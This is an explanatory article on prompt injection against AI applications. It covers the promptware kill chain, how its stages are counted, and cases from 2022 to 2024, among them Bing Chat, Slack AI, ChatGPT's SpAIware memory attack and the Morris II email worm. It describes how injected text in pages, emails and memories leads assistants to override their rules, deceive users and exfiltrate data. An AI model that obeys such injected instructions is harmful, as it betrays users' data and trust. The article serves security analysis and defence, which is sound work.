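# How many stages prompt injection attacks involve, and how attacks on AI applications have changed

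## What counts as a stage

Prompt injection is an attack on AI applications built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in something the application will read, such as a chat message, a web page or an email, and the language model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. Many of these applications can now search mailboxes, send messages and run code, so there may be several steps between the arrival of the attacker's text and the harm. Security researchers call these steps stages. A kill chain is their term for a framework that divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for a place to stop it.

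*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known count. Of the thirty-six published attacks it covers, most have three to five of seven possible stages, and none has more than five. The count depends on the model, since other kill chains divide the stages differently. It also depends on who recorded the attacks, and these were recorded mostly by researchers who built an attack in order to publish it.

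### Why injected instructions work

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. All the text available to it for a prediction makes up its context window. In a typical application, the window holds a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message, and any documents or web pages the software has fetched. The developer thinks of these as different kinds of text, but the model receives them as one sequence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security flaws in such applications to instructions and data not arriving in separate channels. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a short version of the longer study for the website Lawfare, also says that the architecture contains no boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

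*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter's software instructs a language model to score CVs, then supplies the CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the reader to approve him for interview. If the model acts on that line, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

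Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database engine cannot interpret the visitor's text as a command, whatever it contains. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, because the proposed defences all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

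Developers wrap each part of the context window in a tag that marks it as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give some tags more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise which tag surrounded a passage. The same training passages appeared under every tag, so the probes could learn nothing from wording. The researchers then took a conversation that included some of the model's own reasoning and wrapped all of it in user tags. Style outweighed the tags, with the probe on average giving the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and 2% of being user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where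 the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

That result fits what other papers report about labels and warnings in general. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* describes them as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)*, developers typically cannot prove that a model will obey a rule against following instructions tagged as data, and most current methods are best-effort heuristics.

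*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, defines them formally. The context is $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user's message and $d$ the data segments, such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. The language model should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ purely as content. An attacker adds a text $x$, written so that the model treats it as a high-authority instruction. The injection is direct if $x$ goes into $u$ and indirect if it goes into a segment of $d$. The attacker looks for the $x$ most likely to succeed. Success is a matter of probability because the same input can produce different answers on different runs.

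In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected prompt into the application. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never use the application. The attacker only needs to control something the application will read, and one poisoned web page can affect everyone whose assistant opens it.

How far an injection can go depends on what the developer has connected to the language model. A tool is a function that the software runs when the model calls it, for example to send an email or execute a command. An application that can use tools is an agent. It works in a loop in which the model selects a tool, the software runs it, and the result goes into the context window before the model selects again. Each result can bring in text from outside sources. Memory is a set of notes that the application saves and loads into later conversations.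 Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a document store for passages relevant to the user's question and copies them into the context window.

### The kill chain of 2011

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written by three employees of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, did much to establish the practice of dividing computer attacks into stages. It takes the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The military calls these steps a chain because a failure at any one of them interrupts the whole process. The paper deals with well-funded groups that spend years breaking into company and government networks to steal secrets, and it divides such an intrusion into seven phases.

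An intrusion begins with reconnaissance, in which the intruders choose targets, perhaps by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings. In weaponization, they combine an exploit (code that uses a software flaw) with a program for remote access and pack both into a harmless-looking file such as a PDF. Delivery brings the file to the target, often as an attachment. In exploitation, the intruders' code runs, either through a flaw or because somebody clicked. Installation leaves a backdoor on the machine. In command and control (C2), the machine contacts a server that the intruders run, which gives them live access. The last stage is actions on objectives, typically the theft of data.

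The seven phases were meant for planning defenses. A grid in the paper matches them against six things a defender can do: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. For example, a software patch denies exploitation, and a firewall rule can deny command and control (C2). Since intruders have to get through every phase, blocking any one of them stops the attack. Blocking early also gives defenders evidence that helps them detect later attacks, because intruders reuse their tools.

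A successful intrusion in the 2011 model has all seven stages by definition. *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, Lockheed Martin's page on the model, likewise describes the stages as steps adversaries must complete. The number of stages in that model shows how far an intrusion got before someone stopped it, but the number means something different in the newer model.

### The seven promptware stages

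Brodt and colleagues use "promptware" for prompts engineered to behave like malware inside an AI application. Their kill chain also has seven stages and keeps three of the old stage names.

Initial access starts when the attacker tries to plant the text and ends when the text enters the context window. In the CV example, this stage is complete once the recruiter's software passes the document to the language model, even if the hidden line then has no effect on the model's output.

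Privilege escalation means getting the language model past a refusal or restriction, usually with a jailbreak. On an ordinary computer, the term means moving from a limited account to an administrator's. A language model has no accounts, so an attacker gains privilege by getting the model to do things that its training or the system prompt forbids, for example by telling it to play a character to whom the rules do not apply.

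These two stages are harder to separate than they seem. Damianakis and Psounis reserve "jailbreak" for attacks on a model's safety training and define an injection as text that overrides the instructions of an application or user. By that definition, overriding a system prompt is the injection itself. Brodt and colleagues count the arrival of the text as one stage and the override as another, so what Damianakis and Psounis treat as a single act can appear as two stages in Brodt and colleagues' table.

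In reconnaissance, the injected text makes the language model find out which data and tools the application has. An attacker who puts text on a web page cannot know which assistant will open it, so the text might have the model list its tools and then use email if it is available.

Persistence means that the injected text survives beyond one exchange. In the weaker form, called retrieval-dependent, the text stays in a mailbox, calendar or document store and takes effect again only when a search happens to fetch it. The stronger, retrieval-independent form places the text in memory that the application always loads, so a false "preference" saved there returns in every later conversation, whatever the subject.

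Command and control is a channel the attacker can use to send new instructions. For example, a note in an assistant's memory could make it read a web page at the start of each conversation, and the attacker could then change the instructions by editing the page.

Lateral movement is the spread of an attack from the first point of compromise to other agents, applications, users or devices. For example, an email assistant may copy the injected text into the replies it drafts, which the recipients' assistants then read. Spread between apps on the same phone also counts.

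Action on objective is the harm the attacker wanted, such as an assistant sending customer records to an outside address.

An attack need not include all of these stages. Every attack needs entry, and one without an action achieves nothing, but the stages between them are optional to varying degrees. Attackers can skip escalation if they ask for something the application would do anyway. They can skip reconnaissance if they know the product and have written every step in advance, which is common. An attack can also do its damage in a single exchange on a single machine, without persistence or lateral movement. Brodt and colleagues add that attackers may merge stages or carry them out at the same time, and describe the model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

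C2 is the only stage with a firm prerequisite. It requires persistence and an application that fetches content from the internet, because the assistant must return to the attacker's page to collect new instructions. If the conversation ends and no trace of the injected text remains, nothing will send the assistant back to that page. Persistence doesn't require C2, since an injected text can persist for months with the same fixed instructions.

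Reconnaissance has moved from before entry to after it because the word now describes a different activity. In 2011 it meant people studying an organisation, which they had to do before they could build a weapon suited to it. In promptware, the injected text causes the language model to do the exploring, which can happen only once the text is in the context window. The attacker has usually done some research beforehand too, if only to learn that a certain assistant reads calendar entries, but the promptware model has no stage for that work.

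The optional stages also weaken the older claim that blocking any one stage stops an attack. Blocking C2 does nothing against an attack that never uses it. Schneier and colleagues advise defenders to assume that injected text will get in and to stop the attack at a later stage. Of the measures they list, limiting what an agent may do works against the widest range of attacks, because every attack ends in an action.

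### Counting the stages

The stage count of an attack is the number of the seven stages that occur in it, $n = a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_7$, where $a_i$ is 1 if stage $i$ occurs and 0 if it does not. Each stage counts once, even if it is repeated.

In an invented example, a firm's office assistant can search the mailbox and send mail, and its system prompt forbids sending prices outside the firm. An attacker emails a clerk a routine question about a delivery, with white text hidden on the white background below it. Two days later, the clerk asks the assistant to summarise open questions from suppliers, and the software searches the mailbox and copies the email into the context window. The hidden text is disguised as a notice from the IT department that lifts the rule for this supplier. It also includes an instruction to send the current price list to an outside address, and the assistant does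 so.

| Stage | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 1 | The search brings the hidden text into the context window |
| Privilege escalation | 1 | The false notice gets the language model past the rule on prices |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | The attacker guessed beforehand what the assistant could do |
| Persistence | 1 | The email stays in the mailbox, where another search can fetch it |
| Command and control | 0 | The instructions are fixed |
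| Lateral movement | 0 | The text reaches no other agent, application or user |
| Action on objective | 1 | The price list leaves the firm |
| **Stage count** | **4** | |

Small changes in the coding rules or the facts would change the total of four. The email counts as persistent because it could take effect again later. A strict coder who needed to see it take effect twice would score persistence as 0 and count three stages, whereas Brodt and colleagues treat text as persistent if it is in a store that the application repeatedly searches. The count would also be three if the firm had never made the rule about prices, because the same email would have had no restriction to escalate past. The count could rise to five if the hidden text also told the assistant to paste all of that text into outgoing replies.

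The 2011 model would divide the same email attack differently, into five phases: the attacker chose a clerk, wrote the text, delivered it, got it to take effect and obtained the price list. There would be a sixth if sitting in a mailbox counts as installation. The promptware count doesn't list choosing the target or preparing the text as separate stages.

### Messages, skill and damage

The number of stages in an attack can differ from the number of messages. Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, gave away about $47,000 in November 2024 on the 482nd attempt to persuade it. Hundreds of failed messages can belong to the same stage, and Brodt and colleagues count three stages in that attack: a direct message, an escalation and the transfer. One short text can also contain all the stages of an attack, as in an August 2025 demonstration against Google's assistant, where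 a single calendar invitation was enough for five.

The number of stages also doesn't measure the attackers' skill. Hutchins and colleagues describe three attempts by one group of intruders on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first two used a known flaw in Adobe's PDF software. The third used a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about, which is far more valuable to an attacker. Yet the paper's tables list the same six phases for all three attempts, and the defenders kept each one from reaching the seventh. The new flaw changed the content of one phase, but the intruders reused the same backdoor and the server behind it, which helped the defenders block the third attempt. Prompt injections are counted in a similar way. Damianakis and Psounis find that injected texts usually combine several techniques, but four clever ways around one refusal still count as a single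 stage, privilege escalation.

An attack with more stages does not necessarily do more damage. This distinction matters most in practice, because a five-stage attack sounds worse than a three-stage one. CamoLeak, a method for stealing secrets through the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, has three stages in the table of Brodt and colleagues and a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's usual scale. EchoLeak, which drew data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, has four stages and a score of 9.3. CVSS rates how serious a flaw is and does not record losses, but losses need not follow the stage count either. The Freysa attack had three stages and cost real money. Brodt and colleagues hold that the capabilities of the compromised application limit the harm. They do connect stages with risk in another way, arguing that an application is safer if it offers an attacker no persistence, no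 path to other systems and no high-impact actions. That argument covers everything an application would permit, but an attacker who can already reach the payment tool may not need most of it.

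## 2022–2023: the first attacks

The earliest prompt injections were very short. Someone typed an instruction into a program built on a language model, and the model followed it. According to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI security company Preamble privately told OpenAI on 3 May 2022 that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, was open to such attacks. OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day, and Preamble sent more examples and some ideas for reducing the risk later that month. Preamble published this history only on 22 September, when the problem was already public.

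The data scientist Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter on 12 September. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an order to ignore the task and print a mocking phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that the attack required no programming knowledge and was easy to copy.

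The programmer Simon Willison then named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which dealt with software that other people were building on the model. Their programs joined a prewritten prompt to whatever the user typed and sent the result to GPT-3, so any user could change what the program did. Willison also got GPT-3 to reveal the wording of a translation prompt, which would matter to a company whose product depended on a secret prompt.

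Within days, Twitter users were doing this to a live product. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users made it repeat nonsense, disclose its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The start-up had not agreed to this, so these were attacks rather than demonstrations, even if most of the attackers were joking. Brodt and colleagues do not include these attacks among their thirty-six, which start in February 2023.

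### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison called SQL injection the obvious parallel. In both cases, a program combines a developer's command and untrusted text in one string. Parameterised queries had solved the problem for databases, and Willison hoped that GPT-3 might one day accept instructions and data as separate parameters. On this view, prompt injection was a single flaw in how the text was combined, and one repair would fix it. The comparison spread quickly, and Hackaday (2022) opened its 16 September article with it.

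The first attempted fixes failed almost immediately. One OpenAI model already took instructions and input separately, yet it still followed instructions placed in the input. Goodside suggested enclosing the user's text in quotation marks in a fixed format, but another programmer got past that by imitating the format. Others proposed using a second language model to check for injections, but injected text can also include instructions for the checker. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to his first post that separate parameters for instructions and input looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current language models.

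David C goes further and calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies will repeat this pattern by building language models into most of their software before they understand the risk.

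David C would rather treat the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they cannot fix a language model in the same way. He concludes that they should assume someone will trick the model, and should use ordinary code to limit what it can do afterwards. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

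Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison, because they think it understates the possible harm. They describe SQL injection as largely confined to the database, whereas a prompt injection can use any permission or tool the application has. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because SQL injection sometimes lets an attacker run code on the database server, as David C notes. The difference also mattered little in September 2022, when most of the programs under attack could only produce text.

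### Instructions on a web page

By February 2023 Microsoft had added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine, so a language model was reading pages written by strangers. One user caused an early failure by accident. The user had published a critical post about Bing Chat, and when the chatbot was asked to look that user up, it read the post and gave hostile replies. *More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) investigated what somebody could achieve by planting text on purpose, and called the method indirect prompt injection.

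The first version of the paper, from February, describes tests on a chat application that the researchers built around a GPT-3 model, and one test on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The attack on Bing Chat came slightly later. Willison (2023) linked to it on 1 March in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*. A longer version of the paper in May, retitled *Not what you've signed up for*, added Bing Chat and a new test application based on GPT-4.

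The Bing attack starts when a user opens a web page containing the attacker's instructions in Microsoft's Edge browser. If the user allows Bing Chat to read the page from a sidebar, the instructions enter the context window with the rest of the page. In them, the attacker claims that the usual rules no longer apply and tells the model to learn the user's real name without arousing suspicion. Bing Chat answers the user's questions, works in a request for the name and then offers a link with the name in its address. Clicking the link would send the name to the attacker.

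In the researchers' fraud version, Bing Chat told the user they had won an Amazon voucher and should log in through a link to collect it. A third set of instructions made it present a malicious link as a way to confirm the user's Microsoft account. In each case the attacker only had to control the page. The request appeared to come from Microsoft's own chatbot, but the user still had to believe it and click the link.

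Greshake and colleagues put their instructions in local files instead of on public websites so that no outsider would encounter them. They did not measure success rates, but they report that their injected texts often worked on the first attempt. They also made Bing Chat distort its answers. In one session, after being instructed to suppress *The New York Times*, it searched for support on its own and cited an unrelated article as evidence that the newspaper had lost its credibility.

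### Memory, remote control and email in the test application

Brodt and colleagues count three stages in this paper's attacks: a poisoned page, an override of the model's instructions, and data theft or fraud. They write that none of the 2023 incidents they cover showed persistence, command and control (C2) or lateral movement. The paper does demonstrate stored instructions, remotely fetched instructions and spread by email, but only in its researchers' own application, not in a product.

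The GPT-4 version of that application could search the web, read the open page, fetch a URL, handle email and save notes to memory. These tools were mock-ups that returned prepared results, so nothing reached a real website or mailbox.

| Behaviour | What the researchers ran | What they assumed or did not run |
|---|---|---|
| Stored instructions | The model saved an instruction to memory. After a reset, it read the note and followed the instruction again | The attacker already controlled the first session. In the second, the user had to ask for the saved conversation |
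| Remotely fetched instructions | Before answering a question, the model requested a page at the attacker's address and followed the new instruction it received | The attacker already controlled the session. The published run shows one such request, although the instruction applied to all later ones |
| Spread by email | The model read a prepared email, looked up three contacts and sent the email's instructions to each of them | No second assistant received the copies |

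In the first two tests, the new instruction was to talk like a pirate, which made it easy to see whether the model had obeyed.

The stored note fits the weaker, retrieval-dependent form of persistence, because it had no effect until the user asked for it. The remote-control test comes close to C2. Brodt and colleagues require persistence for C2, and the test's instruction to keep checking the attacker's page would have lapsed when the session ended. However, they credit Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, with C2 on the basis of persistence within a single session. By that standard, the 2023 test would also qualify. The email test is a weaker case for lateral movement, because it showed the instructions being copied and sent but not a second assistant acting on them.

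These were also separate tests, so the paper contains no single attack that persisted, received new instructions and spread. Brodt and colleagues describe their collection as attacks on production systems, which is a defensible reason to leave the three tests out, but not to claim that nobody had demonstrated these behaviours in 2023. Their list of the paper's targets also wrongly includes ChatGPT plugins. Greshake and colleagues say they could not test the plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot because they had no access to either. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) had already noted that most of the paper's experiments were manual and ran on testbeds that Greshake and colleagues had made.

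Another of the paper's demonstrations is called "multi-stage", but in a different sense. The researchers hid a 34-token comment in a copy of Wikipedia's page on Albert Einstein, where it made up 1.8% of the context window. The comment made the model search for a keyword, and the search result contained a second, longer set of instructions. An attacker could use this method to keep the text on the public page short and inconspicuous. In the promptware model, both steps would probably belong to initial access.

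### Stealing data through an image address

The Bing attack in the paper required a click. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found a way to get data out of Bing Chat without one, which he describes in *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The method uses Markdown, a simple notation that chat programs convert into headings, links and images. To show an image, a browser requests it from the server named in the image's address, and that address can contain extra text. A language model can therefore send data to an outside server by writing the data into an image address, even if it has no tool for sending anything.

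Rehberger placed his instructions in the text of a web page, where an attacker might use a comment or an advertisement. When the user opened the page and began a conversation, Bing Chat read the instructions with the rest of the page. Following them, it immediately announced that the injection had succeeded, then waited two turns before stealing data. It then wrote an image URL on Rehberger's server that contained an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with any password or secret it had found on the page. The user's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the server.

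The delay showed that the injected text could control the conversation well after Bing Chat had read it. Brodt and colleagues count three stages in this attack, the same number as in the attack by Greshake and colleagues.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that the company had fixed it. As far as he could tell, the fix included a rule that let the browser load images only from a few trusted domains. Such a rule blocks the route by which the data left but does not prevent the injection itself. According to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, Anthropic fixed the same kind of flaw in its own application, while OpenAI, which received a report on 9 April, classified its version as "won't fix".

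### Hidden text in an image

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. On 14 October, *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) described how an image could now carry an injection. One of its examples, according to Lakera's *The Beginner's Guide to Visual Prompt Injections*, used off-white text on a white background. The picture looks empty to a person, but the model reads the text and may treat it as instructions. If someone uploads such a picture and asks what it shows, the person who made it can control the model's answer.

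A few months before GPT-4V, Greshake and colleagues used an image to make LLaVA, a smaller model, misidentify what the image showed. They believed this was the first visual prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues count two stages for the GPT-4V attack, because the image enters the context window and changes the answer without having to overcome any refusal. Images gave attackers another way to inject prompts, but this attack only produced a false answer.

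### What the applications could reach

Bing Chat could read the open page, search the web and reply. An attacker who controlled its output could mislead the user or steal the text it was reading. In Rehberger's demonstration, the stolen secret was on the same page as the malicious text. Microsoft had also limited conversation length in February 2023, after the chatbot produced some unsettling replies.

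Memory was even rarer. Greshake and colleagues had to add a store of notes to their application, and wrote that real products seemed likely to get something similar. Their first test application discarded tool results after each answer, so injected text could carry over into the next exchange only by making the model repeat it in the reply.

The models' limitations also hindered attacks. The GPT-3 model in the February tests often stopped following the injected task, and the researchers had difficulty getting it to keep fetching new instructions over several exchanges. GPT-4 followed complex instructions much better, which made it more useful to both users and attackers.

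Plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, soon extended what an attack could reach. Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, published on Embrace The Red, describes the earlier demonstrations as mostly amusing and harmless, such as chatbots that talked like pirates. In May 2023 he demonstrated an attack that read a user's email. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes how ChatGPT used one plugin to open a web page containing the injection, which made it call a second plugin to fetch the latest message from the user's Gmail account. ChatGPT then summarised the message and sent out the summary by having the first plugin open a web address that contained it.

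This was a demonstration in a real product, and Brodt and colleagues do not include it among the three attacks they count from 2023. Their definition of lateral movement includes cases in which one compromised component of an application triggers another, and the step from the web plugin to the email plugin arguably meets that definition.

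## 2024: attacks that persist, spread and take new orders

In the 2023 attacks on real products, the injected text stopped working when the conversation ended. During 2024, software companies connected assistants to message archives and gave them long-term memory, so injected text could remain after a conversation. Researchers soon demonstrated attacks that persisted this way, copied themselves to other people's assistants or fetched new instructions from the internet. Brodt and colleagues cover twelve attacks from 2024, the year persistence, lateral movement, command and control (C2) and reconnaissance first appear in their table.

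### A message waiting in Slack

Slack is a workplace chat service, and Slack AI answers questions about a company's messages. It retrieves passages from all the messages the person asking can see, public and private. Members can search every public channel, including ones they have never joined.

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, describes how one member could use this to steal another's secrets. In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key (a password that one program uses to access another) in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted a message that mentioned the key by name. The message instructed Slack AI to show an error notice with a link for logging in again, and to put the key in the link's address. When the developer later asked Slack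 AI for the key, the search fetched both the developer's note and the attacker's message. Slack AI displayed the false notice, and clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker had no access to the private channel, but Slack AI could read it on the developer's behalf. The theft was also hard to trace, because Slack AI cited only the developer's own channel as its source and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second version of the attack, a user who asked about messages from a particular colleague, such as their manager, was given a link to a phishing page.

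This is retrieval-dependent persistence, and the attack may work only once or not at all. The planted message may be one of many thousands in the workspace, and Slack AI reads it only if the search ranks it among the messages most relevant to somebody's question. If nobody asks about that key again, or if enough other messages match the question better, the planted text does nothing. An attacker can pick a subject that people often ask about, but can't ensure that anyone will ask.

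Brodt and colleagues count four stages in the Slack AI attack: a planted message, an override of instructions, persistence and theft. The override is debatable, because PromptArmor's message did not try to get Slack AI to ignore any rule. It was written as if it were part of the answer to the developer's question. Under a stricter definition, where an override must overcome a restriction, the attack has three stages.

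PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. The reply did not explain how a key from a private channel had ended up in the attacker's link. PromptArmor published its post on 20 August, and Willison (2024) explained the attack on his blog the same day. Slack announced a patch the next day. Two news reports on the patch describe different dangers, both of which PromptArmor had demonstrated: SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* and Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels*.

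On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI had also begun to read uploaded documents and Google Drive files. An attacker might then not have needed a Slack account, because an employee could upload a PDF without knowing it contained hidden instructions. PromptArmor thought this was very likely to work but had finished its tests before the change.

### A false memory in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024. It extended the feature to free and paying users at the start of September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

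Johann Rehberger, who had found the image attack on Bing Chat, discovered that a website could make ChatGPT save false memories. He reported this in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, he planted a memory that made ChatGPT stop working for its user, in that conversation and in later ones, until the user found and deleted the memory.

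His next demonstration, SpAIware, combined false memories with the image method from 2023. OpenAI had added a check in December 2023 to stop ChatGPT from loading images from untrusted addresses. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the check ran in the user's copy of the application, and at first only the web version had it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and OpenAI then released apps for macOS and Android with the same gap.

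The attack begins when a user of the macOS app has ChatGPT open a malicious website or document. Text in the site or document makes ChatGPT save an instruction with its memory tool. From then on, ChatGPT adds an invisible image to its replies, and the image's address carries the user's message and ChatGPT's answer to the attacker. Closing the conversation does not stop the attack, because the next one starts with the same instruction.

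Unlike Slack AI, which needs a matching question to retrieve planted text, ChatGPT loads its memory into every new conversation. Brodt and colleagues therefore call this form of persistence guaranteed. Only the loading is guaranteed, however, because a language model may still fail to follow an instruction in its context window. Researchers did not measure how often planted memories take effect until later experiments. Users could also delete the memory, switch the feature off or start a temporary chat without it. Getting the instruction into memory also took some work, because the text on Rehberger's website stopped working in July and he had to find a new version.

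Rehberger sent OpenAI the full demonstration in June, and the company fixed the macOS app in September. The fix closed the route through images but did not stop websites from planting memories, which an attacker could still use to mislead the user or disable the assistant. In January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, the security company Radware also planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

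Brodt and colleagues' table lists four stages for both SpAIware and the Slack AI attack. But in the Slack attack, a user had to ask a matching question and click a link for each theft, while SpAIware could copy every conversation after a single visit to a web page.

### A worm in the mailbox

In March, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented Morris II, the earliest attack in the table with persistence or lateral movement. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next. Morris II is named after the Morris worm of 1988, the first to spread over the internet.

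Morris II targets an email assistant that uses old emails to draft replies. The assistant stores every message in a searchable database. When a new email arrives, the assistant looks for similar ones and gives them to the language model as background. The attacker sends an email containing a role-play jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the reply, and an instruction to add private details from the other emails in the context window.

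At first, the assistant may only store the email. Later, someone else writes to the victim, and the search fetches the attacker's email as background for the reply. The language model follows the email's instructions, so the reply contains private details and a copy of the injected text. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process can repeat.

Cohen and colleagues write the central property as

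$$G(w \parallel x \parallel y) \rightarrow \text{payload} \parallel x$$

where $G$ is the language model, $\parallel$ joins pieces of text, $x$ is the injected text, and $w$ and $y$ are whatever surrounds it. The payload is the harmful output, in this case the private details. Because $x$ comes out of the model again, the next assistant receives what the previous one received.

The researchers tested the worm only in an email application of their own, so as not to release it into the world. They used 50 real emails from one researcher's account and two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. For the worm to spread, the search must fetch the malicious email, and the model must then both copy the text and leak some data:

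$$P(\text{spread}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{copied and leaked, once retrieved})$$

With Gemini Pro, these probabilities moved in opposite directions as the search returned more emails.

| Emails given to the model | Worm retrieved | Copied and leaked, once retrieved | Worm spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | once in 2–5 emails |
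| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about once in 10 emails |

Gemini always followed the worm's instructions when the context window held few emails, but the search seldom found the worm at that setting. When the search returned many emails, it usually found the worm, but Gemini often failed to carry out the instructions. GPT-4 was less sensitive to context length and followed the instructions 30–50% of the time when it received 15 emails or more. However, the test mailbox held only 50 emails, so at the largest setting the search returned all of them and could not have missed the worm.

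A second test, in the January 2025 version, used a public dataset of emails from Enron, an American energy company. Cohen and colleagues chose 20 employees, took 100 emails from each and added the worm to every mailbox. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write replies, expand drafts and compose new emails from a subject line, 3,000 times in all. When the model received 20 emails as background, the worm spread in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. It spread less often in new emails because the subject lines matched the worm's text poorly.

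The worm's opening words strongly affected how often it was retrieved. Cohen and colleagues put different harmless paragraphs in front of the same instructions. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the worm 77.1% of the time if the email opened with Wikipedia's introduction to Enron, and 19.5% of the time if it opened with a friendly greeting. An attacker who knows where the victims work can therefore make retrieval more likely by opening the email with text about their employer.

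Even so, the best opening did only slightly better than chance, because a search that picked 70% of the emails at random would have retrieved the worm 70% of the time. Similarly, the 20% spread rate is about the share of the mailbox that the search returned. These results are weak evidence about a real account with tens of thousands of emails, where twenty search results are a tiny fraction. The worm would probably spread much more slowly there, unless its text closely matched what people were writing about.

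Another experiment tested whether the worm's text would survive repeated copying. The researchers passed the worm along chains of 20 employees and placed it in the context window each time, so the results did not depend on retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Flash reproduced the text exactly and leaked data in more than 90% of cases up to the eleventh copy. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on the number of emails in the context window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the twentieth copy. These figures may understate the worm's ability to survive copying, since a copy with one altered word counted as a failure.

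The private details go to whoever the victim happens to be writing to, not to the attacker, because the injected text affects what the assistant writes but the email program determines who receives it. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing people. Someone who read the draft before sending it would probably notice the leak, because the email includes the worm's instructions in full.

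A variant from March 2024 does not depend on retrieval. The researchers hid the instructions in an image attached to an email and used an assistant that decides what to do with incoming mail. The model's output made the application forward the image immediately, so each infection led directly to the next.

Cohen and colleagues reported the worm to OpenAI and Google, and later to LangChain, whose software they had used to build the email application. No particular product had a flaw to patch. They proposed a filter that compares the language model's input with its output and raises an alarm if the two are too similar. In their tests it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. *Here Comes the AI Worm* has remained a laboratory result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as proof that such a worm is feasible, not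 as a worm observed on public email systems.

Brodt and colleagues call Morris II the first attack with five stages. They describe their collection as attacks on production systems, but the worm ran only in its researchers' own application. They leave out the comparable 2023 tests by Greshake and colleagues, so part of the jump from 2023 to 2024 comes from which laboratory tests they chose.

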